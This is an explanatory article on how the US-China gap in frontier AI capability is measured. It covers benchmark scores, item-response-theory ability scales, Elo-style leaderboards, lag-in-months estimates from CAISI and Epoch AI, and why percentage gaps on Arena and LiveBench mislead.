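# Has a national gap in frontier AI capability closed? How the question is measured and what laboratories' own results can show

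## What does it mean for one country's AI to have caught up with another's?

A national gap in AI capability is the difference between what one country's most capable AI models can do and what another's can. Most attempts to measure such a gap compare the United States, which took a clear early lead when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, with China, whose companies have been following since. Researchers estimate the gap by giving models from both countries the same tasks, comparing the results, and expressing the difference in points, percentages or months.

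In 2026 these estimates disagreed widely. In April the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026), described the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed". About two weeks later CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed the best Chinese model it had tested about eight months behind the frontier. In October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial data company's research arm, put the gap at 3 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

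Estimates of the gap differ partly because they use different metrics. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, compared three metrics in March and found that the measured gap varied nearly fivefold between them. But much of the disagreement arises because "caught up" can mean several things, and a country may have achieved one of them without the others.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given date, so a model loses that status as better ones appear. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the field in March 2023. By August 2025, GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's new range, scored well above it on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI builds by combining many tests.

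Those tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark may consist of competition mathematics, another of practice systems that the model has to break into. The choice of benchmark strongly affects how large the gap appears. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 96% on problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a test of rewriting software tools in a different programming language, the Chinese model scored 44% and the American one 78%. The mathematics test could barely distinguish the two models because both were close to the maximum score, a problem researchers call saturation.

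Models also differ in who can access them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the weights), so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer or the developer's partners. Most leading Chinese developers release their best models as open weights, as 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* points out, while the American leaders mostly keep theirs closed. An evaluator can therefore run a typical Chinese model on its own machines, but needs the developer's cooperation to test a typical American one.

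A score depends on more than the model. In many tests the model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory, and a better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. Safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse certain requests, can lower the score. A model that refuses to attempt a hacking task gets a zero, just as it would if it lacked the skill. It also matters who ran the test. When a score is self-reported, the model's developer chose the benchmarks and the settings. Stanford HAI notes that independent tests have in some cases found models doing worse than their developers reported.

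### Four different claims

The most common claim is that the two countries' best models get about the same score on a given test on a given date. The difference between those scores is the score gap.

A second claim concerns time. The lag is the time between the leading country first reaching a level of capability and the following country reaching it. In this sense, the follower has caught up when it reaches each new level as early as the leader does.

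Catching up can also mean only that the follower has reached a fixed threshold, such as completing a particular cyberattack in a simulation. Or it can mean that the follower could keep producing frontier models without the leader's chips, models and research.

Answers to this question can differ widely, as an invented example shows. AI systems from two countries, A and B, take the same test, scored out of 100.

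| | January 2030 | July 2030 | January 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A's best model | 70 | 88 | 91 |
| Country B's best model | 50 | 70 | 88 |

B trails A by 18 points in July 2030 and by only 3 six months later, so the gap in scores has almost vanished. But the time lag hasn't changed, because B reached both 70 and 88 six months after A did. The score gap shrank because A gained only 3 points in the second half-year. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether A's developers slowed down or the test had little room left above 88.

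If A had released nothing after July, B would have reduced the score gap to zero in January, but its lag would still have been six months.

Now suppose that one task in the test is to take over a simulated company network from start to finish. A's model first managed it in July 2030 and B's in January 2031. B has caught up on that task, and nothing A builds later will change that, but B is still behind on a harder task that only A's newest model can do. Suppose also that B's engineers trained their January model partly on answers from A's July model, using chips that only A's companies design, and that without this help they would have needed until the end of 2031. Measured by what it could have done unaided, B is nearly a year and a half behind A.

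All of these readings appear in the debate, and the threshold reading is common where the worry is security. 80,000 Hours calls Claude Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns, and expects a Chinese model just as good within months. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes Mythos as able to find software vulnerabilities that the best human experts had missed, and assumes that China will develop comparable technology. For someone defending a hospital or a power grid, the date when a hostile user could first have such a tool matters more than whether the leader has since built a better one.

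People who agree about the scores still disagree about how much progress China could make unaided. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University puts China two to three months behind the US in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In the same article, his Tsinghua colleague Tang Jie says that China still has to catch up in high-end chips and the fundamental architecture of AI, and needs more homegrown breakthroughs. Both can be right. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow America's lead. The second figure is much less certain because nobody has observed China cut off from American AI. It relies on a calculation of how large a lead America's greater computing power should produce.

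In late 2026, the US government tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American developers strengthened their defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that the gap, put at three to six months, could grow to about nine. If it does, that would suggest that Chinese developers had stayed close partly by using American chips and models, though a burst of progress in American laboratories could also widen the gap.

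### Which model stands for the country?

Comparing countries' AI requires choosing models to represent them, usually the single best model that each country's companies have released. CAISI compares countries in this way, and so does Stanford HAI in its headline figure. This method leaves out models that companies are holding back before launch. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that the Chinese developer Z.ai probably waits days to release a model and its American rivals months, which favours the Chinese side in such comparisons.

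The answer can depend on which American model is used for comparison. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published its own results on 35 benchmarks. By a blogger's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The same results could therefore support a headline that China was ahead, about level or behind.

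Countries can also be compared by the average rating of their leading firms, but the result depends on which firms are counted as leading. Stanford HAI gives March 2026 ratings for selected companies on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The best American model leads the best Chinese one by 39 points. The five American companies on the list average 1,462 and the two Chinese companies 1,437, a lead of 25. Without Meta, whose rating had barely moved in a year and was below those of both Chinese firms, the American lead is 57.

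Countries also differ in how many strong models they have. A country with one excellent model and few other strong ones can match a rival's best for a time, then fall behind when its one strong company has a bad year. The Straits Times reports that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese in the ranking behind Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 per cent figure. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites Stanford's count of 50 top models from the United States and 30 from China.

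The leading country's position can also depend on a few companies. When Kimi K3 came out, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. America's lead over China on that ranking therefore depended on two companies, without which the top model would have been Chinese. By mid-September, two months later, K3 had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The American lead then depended on four companies.

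Any national comparison also needs a rule, based on ownership or location, for deciding which country a model belongs to. Epoch AI states that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, but its data table lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and the United Kingdom. In that table, DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the following month. If Gemini 3 Pro were counted as British, one could claim that Britain had caught up with the United States that winter. Few people would accept this, since Google is an American company.

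### Who uses the answer

According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition. Much of the interest in the gap comes from export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and after each report of a narrowing gap, some people argue again that the restrictions have failed. Others see a narrow gap as a reason to tighten them.

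Decisions about releasing and using models also depend on whether the gap has closed. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) lists three open questions: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. Withholding an American model from foreign customers achieves little if they can download a Chinese one that is nearly as good.

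The gap matters most in arguments about whether to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would permit a slowdown, and nobody had a clear answer. She suspects that no number would satisfy them, because people discussing the gap keep shifting from models to other things, such as talent, electricity and the spread of AI through the economy.

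She has a point. Rogelberg's article, for instance, moves from model scores to China's 295,000 industrial robot installations against America's 34,200. JPMorganChase argues that China is betting on wide deployment more than on having the best model. If so, China could succeed on its own terms without closing the gap at the frontier. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee, said that the United States would hold the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute" and the race to human-level AI. His conclusion depends heavily on that condition. These are real questions about national power, but none of them can be answered with a benchmark score.

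The unaided lag may matter most for the slowdown debate. ChinaTalk argues that if Chinese developers depend on following American models, a slower American frontier slows them too, so the lead shrinks by less than the length of the delay. Amodei's rule assumes that the rival's pace stays the same when the American frontier slows.

Under the rule as it stands, a government that believes its lead is one month when it is really eight gives up as much as seven months of safety testing that it had time for, and it may scrap chip controls that were working. If it believes the lead is eight months when it is really one, a six-month pause leaves its companies five months behind, and the people guarding its networks face attackers who have the new tools long before they had planned to.

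## How are test scores turned into a lag in months?

To turn test scores into a lag in months, analysts combine each model's results into one ability score, then look up when the leading country first had a model with the follower's score. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 1 May 2026, is a good example because the agency published its formula and weights. It also published the scores of four models on nine benchmarks. These are a small part of the results behind its estimate of a lag of about eight months, which drew on 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

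### From solved tasks to an ability score

CAISI took its method from item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. Percentages are a poor way to compare students who sat different papers, since one paper may be harder. IRT gets round this by estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the record of who answered what correctly. CAISI treated AI models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. It chose the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty:

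p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and e is about 2.718. If ability equals difficulty, the model solves the task half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 95% of the time if its ability is three units above. Software then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the whole table of successes and failures.

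This simplicity has a drawback. Under the Rasch model, when every AI model takes the same tasks, the number solved contains all the information about ability, regardless of which tasks were solved. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, lists this property, called the sufficiency of sum scores, among the reasons for the Rasch model's special status. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a problem case in which an AI model fails easy tasks but passes much harder ones. Its total may look ordinary even though a single ability score describes it badly.

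CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and, within a domain, equal weight to each benchmark. Its cyber benchmark has 285 hacking challenges and one of its mathematics benchmarks has 30 problems, so hacking would have far outweighed mathematics if every task had counted equally.

### What a gap of 460 points means

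CAISI reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap of 460 points.

On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A 460-point lead therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1, which means it solves the task about 93% of the time.

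The same gap affects success rates differently on hard and easy tasks. If V4 Pro solves a hard task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time. If V4 Pro solves an easy task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time, a difference that would be hard to detect with a short test.

A 400-point lead means the stronger model has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves it 50% of the time, the stronger one solves it 91% of the time. A chart caption in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* mistakenly describes 400 points as a tenfold jump in probability, which is impossible for any task the weaker model already solves more than a tenth of the time.

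### Which tests produced the gap

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held-out) | 44% | 78% |
| | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 79% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held-out) | 46% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 100% |
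| | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% |

The two models are almost level in mathematics and close in the natural sciences. Nearly all of the gap comes from three benchmarks, which test hacking, rewriting software tools in another language (PortBench), and solving abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2). The tasks in the last two are held out, meaning they aren't public, so a developer is unlikely to have trained a model on them. The hacking challenges are public, so the use of held-out tasks can't be the only reason the gap is concentrated in these three benchmarks.

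Even on the three benchmarks with the widest gaps, the difference in odds is much less than fourteenfold. On PortBench, GPT-5.5's odds are only about four and a half times V4 Pro's. This is probably largely because averaging over easy and hard tasks understates the difference in odds on any single task. If V4 Pro solved half of a benchmark's tasks 98% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, its average would be about 52%. Multiplying its odds by 14 on every task would raise that average only to 71%, because the easy half has almost no room for improvement.

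The result depends heavily on how the tests are weighted. Going by the percentages alone, V4 Pro trails by an average of 20 points if the five domains count equally, as they do in CAISI's analysis. If the nine benchmarks count equally, mathematics counts three times and cyber once, and the average falls to 14. Without cyber and abstract reasoning, it is 9. These averages aren't CAISI's ability scores, but they show how much a defensible change in the test mix can move the result. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it didn't pick them to make V4 Pro look weak. It still had to choose them, and there is no neutral list of what AI capability consists of.

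The lag can depend on the domain tested, even when the same agency evaluates the same model with the same method. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In cyber, it was similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind overall and a little over four months behind in cyber.

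The estimates of China's overall lag, eight months in May and six in July, are not directly comparable because the tests changed. The July results table omits abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, and adds a cyber benchmark. By then, the mathematics tests could also barely distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. On SMT 2025, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview scored 95.0%.

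### From a score to a date

CAISI plotted each model's ability score against its release date. It then fitted one straight line to the American frontier models and another to the Chinese ones using least squares, the standard method, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines. For V4 Pro, this means finding the earlier date at which the American line reached the same score.

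CAISI found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched models that were only about two months old.

A lag measured this way is the time since the leader reached the follower's present level, not the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. In *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, tomwong001 estimated from CAISI's chart that the Chinese line rose from about 150 with DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 to about 800 with V4 Pro, a gain of 650 points in 15 months. At that pace, Chinese developers would need between ten and eleven months to gain the 460 points that separated V4 Pro from GPT-5.5. The readings are rough, and tomwong001 thinks the two countries' lines have similar slopes, which would make the lag roughly constant.

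One advantage of measuring a lag in months rather than points is that the result need not change when the scale does. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that indices of this kind lack a sound unit. A gain of 100 points at the bottom of the scale may not be the same amount of progress as 100 points at the top. If parts of the scale were stretched and others squeezed, but the models stayed in the same order, V4 Pro would still match GPT-5, and GPT-5 would still be eight months older. The gap in points would change, and so would any straight line drawn through the scores.

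The article's other criticism is that benchmarks depend heavily on the models they measure. Converting points into months does not fix this. If researchers keep designing new tests around tasks that current models do poorly on, the tests will affect how the models rank as well as the distances between them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has the longest published record of the gap between American and Chinese models. Its index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses a slightly richer version of CAISI's formula, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

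expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The added parameter, α, is the benchmark's slope, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. In Epoch's example of two equally difficult benchmarks, a model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI.

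Epoch AI sets its scale by scoring Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, the best models cross the useful range of a test like ARC-AGI in about eleven months. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end are poor measures of ability.

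Epoch AI compared Chinese and American models day by day. For each day, it took the best Chinese model so far and measured the time since the best American model was last no better, counting scores within one point as equal. Since 2023, this lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 months because no Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024.

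The newest models in that study date from December 2025, so its seven-month figure can't show how far behind Kimi K3 or any other 2026 model is. The table below applies the one-point rule to Epoch's later scores, from 1 September 2026, to give the lags for four Chinese models on the day each came out. The last column instead uses the straight line that Epoch fitted to the frontier.

| Chinese model and release date | ECI | Latest American frontier model matched | Lag from that model's release | Lag from Epoch's trend line |
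|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 6.4 months | 7.6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 24 April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 months | 9.2 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max, 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.0 months | 6.4 months |
| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 5.3 months | 5.1 months |

Epoch's index, like CAISI's evaluation, puts V4 Pro about level with GPT-5. The two aren't fully independent, since benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond are widely used, but their methods differ enough that the agreement is some evidence for the result. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but by Epoch's scores it may not have been the best Chinese model at the time. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI had released four days before V4 Pro, scored slightly higher, and China's lag that week was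 between six and eight months rather than eight or nine.

By July, Kimi K3 had reduced the lag to about five months. This figure isn't comparable with the historical average of seven months. It was measured on release day, when a model's lag is lowest, whereas Epoch's average also includes the days between releases. On 1 September, K3 was still the best Chinese model in the data, and its lag had grown to nearly seven months.

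It is also unclear which date the lag should be measured from. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, was better than OpenAI's o1-mini, released four months earlier, but worse than o1, released five weeks earlier. The lag could be four months, because the American frontier had reached o1-mini's level by then, or five weeks, because no American model was better than R1 until o1. Epoch's description of its method seems closer to the five-week measure, but a minimum lag of four months over the whole period fits the four-month measure.

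### Four months or seven?

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), a further study from Epoch, shows how much the definition of the lag matters. It compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The open models trailed by four months on average, and by 8 index points. At the frontier's rate of 14 points a year, however, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

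The two results come from different comparisons. To get the 8 points, Epoch AI subtracted the best open model's central score from the best closed model's on each day. To get the four months, it looked for the last date when the closed frontier was not *significantly* better than the open model. It tested this by bootstrapping, which means drawing benchmark results at random from the full set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the index many times. If the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up.

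That is a generous test. Suppose the open model is 3 points behind and the margin of error (one standard deviation) on the difference is 2 points. The open model will score higher in about 7% of recalculations, so it counts as level, even though it is two and a half months behind on the best estimate. Epoch reports that the lag would be six months if the test required the open model's central score to be higher.

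The remaining difference between six and seven months is small enough to ignore. The 8-point estimate has a 90% interval of 7 to 11, and 7 points take exactly six months at the average rate. The frontier also moves in jumps, so an average rate can't convert points into months exactly over only five months.

Six months is therefore the best estimate from this study, while four months is closer to the shortest lag that the data can't rule out. Under the generous test, a model with a less precise score will also come out ahead by luck more often, so a follower that few people have tested will seem closer to the frontier than an equally good one that many people have tested.

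Epoch adds that both figures probably understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

Open-weight models and Chinese models are different categories, although people often quote this study as a measure of China's lag and Epoch notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. An earlier Epoch study put the average lag of open models between January 2023 and October 2025 at three months, while Chinese models averaged seven months over nearly the same period. One reason for the difference is that Meta, an American company, was then publishing strong open models. In July 2024 its Llama 3.1-405B scored about 129 on the index, compared with about 125 for the best Chinese model at the time. Some of the remaining difference may come from a different rule for when a model has caught up.

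### How uncertain is the lag?

Published error margins are often the smallest part of the uncertainty. CAISI gives V4 Pro a score of 800, with a 95% interval of 28 points either way. If V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, the American frontier gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 a month. The interval therefore equals about half a month in each direction. It covers chance variation from the particular tasks used, but not the choice of benchmarks, which can shift the result by much more.

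Some scores also rest on little evidence. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and used the IRT model to estimate its results on the rest, which gave a score of 32%. There is precedent for this. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* cites a 2025 study by Kipnis and colleagues, who used the same family of methods to cut six benchmarks to less than 3% of their 28,632 tasks. But the 32% was V4 Pro's only cyber score in CAISI's results table, and cyber has a fifth of the weight. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had to estimate K3's overall cyber ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, and therefore gave it a wider interval than the other models.

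Missing results are a wider problem in this work because hardly any model has been run on every test. Stanford AIMS Lab stresses that the missing results aren't random, since newer models tend to be more capable. Evaluators stop running old benchmarks once the best models have mastered them, and they rarely go back to run old models on new ones. CAISI's trend charts use retired tests such as Cybench and MMLU Pro for the earlier models. Comparing a 2025 model with a 2026 model therefore depends on the few tests and models that overlap.

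On Epoch's index, the 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Its lag on release would have been 7.1 months at the bottom of that range and 4.4 months at the top. A small difference in score can also change the lag by months. V4 Pro was matched to GPT-5, which gave it a lag of 8.5 months. GPT-5 Pro, released two months after GPT-5, scored 1.05 points above V4 Pro, just outside Epoch's one-point rule. If the difference had been 0.06 points smaller, V4 Pro would have been matched to GPT-5 Pro, and its lag would have been 6.5 months.

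A model's score can also change later, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as results come in. Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was 1.7 points below OpenAI's o3 in the data behind Epoch's study of the two countries, but 0.95 points below in the September data. So under the one-point rule, whether China had matched o3 by the end of 2025 depends on which version of the data is used.

Each country's frontier consists of a handful of releases, so one launch can change the estimated lag substantially. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model in Epoch's data was Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag was 7.9 months. Kimi K3 reduced it to 5.3 months the next day.

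The choice of dates can matter as much as the scores. Epoch's tables give two dates for o3: 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released it. Using the announcement date would add four months to the lag of any Chinese model that matched o3. Comparing K3 with the wrong American model has an even larger effect. K3 came out 49 days after Claude Opus 4.8. Epoch scores the two within a point of each other, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on most of Moonshot's benchmarks by scaling01's count. The lag is longer than 49 days, though, because OpenAI had already released a slightly stronger model than Opus 4.8 in March.

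A single scale may be too simple. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* refits the index with four separate abilities per model. It cites an earlier analysis in which Epoch found a second pattern in benchmark results besides general capability and named it "Claudiness" after Anthropic's models. If Chinese and American models differ in their mix of skills, each skill has its own lag, and the average depends on how much the tests cover each one. CAISI's two results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this.

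Finally, the most recent gaps are still open when they are measured. One way to measure the lag is to count the months until a Chinese model came within a point of each American frontier model. In the September data, the five frontier models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 went unmatched for between 5.3 and 7.8 months, with an average of 6.4. The three that followed were still unmatched on 1 September. Statisticians call such unfinished waits censored. Leaving them out biases the average downwards, because short waits finish first. Of the four American frontier models released between January and June 2026, a Chinese model had matched only GPT-5.3 Codex, after 5.3 months. Someone who averaged only the completed waits for that year would report 5.3 months and conclude that the gap was narrowing, even though GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, had already gone unmatched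 for 5.9 months.

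## Why do some leaderboards show the two countries almost level?

Some widely quoted leaderboards put the best Chinese models within 3% of the best American ones, in the same year that CAISI and Epoch AI measured lags of roughly five to nine months. The best-known figures are Stanford HAI's 2.7%, from March 2026, which is based on users' votes on Arena, and Bloomberg Intelligence's 3%, from October, which is based on a test where the leading models already score above 80%. Both percentages depend heavily on the scale and tasks used to calculate them.

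### Arena and the 2.7% gap

On Arena, formerly LMArena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then calculates the ratings that best fit thousands of these votes, so beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. The ratings are on an Elo-like scale, as CAISI's are.

When Stanford HAI exported these ratings in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower rating.

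That percentage means very little, because only the differences between ratings carry information. Under the standard formula for Elo ratings, a model's expected share of wins depends on its lead in points, d:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 39-point lead implies that people will prefer the American model's answer to the Chinese model's in about 56 of 100 blind comparisons.

Subtracting 1,000 from every Arena rating would leave every prediction unchanged, because the differences between ratings would stay the same. But the two models would then have 503 and 464 points, and the gap would grow from 2.7% to 8.4%. Adding 10,000 to the original ratings would shrink it to 0.3%. Whoever runs such a scale chooses its starting point by convention. For its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which rates models on work tasks, Artificial Analysis fixed one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at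 1,600. The percentage also depends on which rating is used as the divisor. Stanford HAI gives the gap between the best closed and open-weight models as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. The gap is 49 points, which is 3.3% of the higher rating and 3.4% of the lower.

A win rate of 56% is a small advantage, but it could hide a large one on difficult requests. Suppose four-fifths of requests are simple and both models handle them equally well, so the votes on them split evenly. If people prefer model A's answer 80% of the time on the remaining fifth, A wins 56% of all votes. On the difficult requests alone, its lead would be about 240 points. The overall rating would be the same if A were slightly better at everything.

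Arena's 39 points aren't comparable with the 460 points CAISI found between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, because Arena's points describe the odds of winning a vote and CAISI's describe the odds of solving a task. When both answers are correct, a voter has to choose on other grounds, such as style. Stanford HAI warns that the answers people prefer may not be the correct ones, and recommends using Arena alongside other tests rather than as an absolute measure of quality.

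Arena's separate rankings for text and for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, illustrate the difference. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* gives results from 7 July 2026. OpenAI's best model came tenth for text, but its GPT-5.5 scored 8.7% above the average model for agents. In the same agent ranking, Claude Fable 5 scored 16.6% above average and the Chinese GLM-5.2 scored 6.6% above, so the Chinese model was close to OpenAI's but a long way behind Anthropic's.

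Arena's history shows that Chinese models have improved greatly relative to American ones. In May 2023, according to Rogelberg, the best American model scored above 1,300 and the best Chinese one below 1,000. A model with a 300-point lead should win about 85% of votes. By February 2025, DeepSeek R1 was only 5 points behind OpenAI's o1, a gap so small that each should win about half the votes. The gap that Stanford HAI described as "effectively closed" in March 2026 was wider than it had been a year earlier, though still small.

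Press reports made the fall harder to interpret by mixing units. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) says that the gap shrank to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The earlier figures are differences in scores on ordinary benchmarks, while the 2.7% is a percentage of an Arena rating, so they can't be compared. Stanford HAI's method gives an Arena gap of more than 30% for May 2023.

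### LiveBench and the 3% gap

Bloomberg Intelligence's figure comes from LiveBench, a test whose questions have definite right answers. Its designers explain in *LiveBench* that they wanted to avoid contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, and the biases of human or AI judges. The test covers mathematics, reasoning, data analysis, language, coding and following instructions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *LiveBench* documentation. The designers replace all the questions every six months and delay publishing the newest ones.

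Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led LiveBench in September 2026 with a score of 83.4, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, according to ABC Color's *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE.UU. en IA* (2026). The difference is 2.3 points, or about 3%.

Unlike an Arena rating, a LiveBench score has a real zero, so it makes sense to compare scores by percentage. DeepSeek's model earned about 3% fewer marks than Anthropic's. But DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 marks and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost about 14% more. The second comparison may matter more to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

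As models approach the top of a test, the percentage gap between them shrinks even if their relative ability stays the same. The table below gives an invented example in which the leader always has three times the follower's odds of solving a task. (For simplicity, all tasks are equally hard.)

| Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap as a share of the leader's score | Follower's failures compared with the leader's |
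|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 44% | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 75% | 17% | 2.5 times |
| 97% | 92% | 6% | 2.8 times |

Saturation can make the follower appear to be catching up. On this test, the measured gap would fall from 44% to 6% even though the follower was as far behind as before.

Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates followed a similar path. The gap averaged 10% to 15% over the year before June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and was 9% in May, 6% in June and 3% in September. Saturation and changes in the questions may each explain some of that fall, but saturation is unlikely to explain all of it. In the invented example, the follower's failures become more frequent relative to the leader's as the scores rise. DeepSeek's model failed only 14% more often than the leader, which suggests it really was close on the kind of question LiveBench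 uses.

How close the two models are depends partly on how many of LiveBench's marks a perfect model could earn. Stanford HAI cites a review of nine widely used benchmarks that found between 2% and 42% of the questions to be invalid, for example because the official answer was wrong. LiveBench wasn't among the nine, and its error rate may be low. But if 12 of its 100 marks were impossible to earn, Anthropic's model would have lost 4.6 of the 88 available marks and DeepSeek's 6.9, which is 50% more. When scores are high, a modest number of invalid questions can make the relative difference between two models look much smaller than it is.

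Replacing or hiding the questions protects against memorisation, but models can still become good enough to answer new ones. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) studied many benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated. Benchmarks with hidden test data were no better protected from saturation than public ones, though those written by experts lasted longer than crowdsourced ones.

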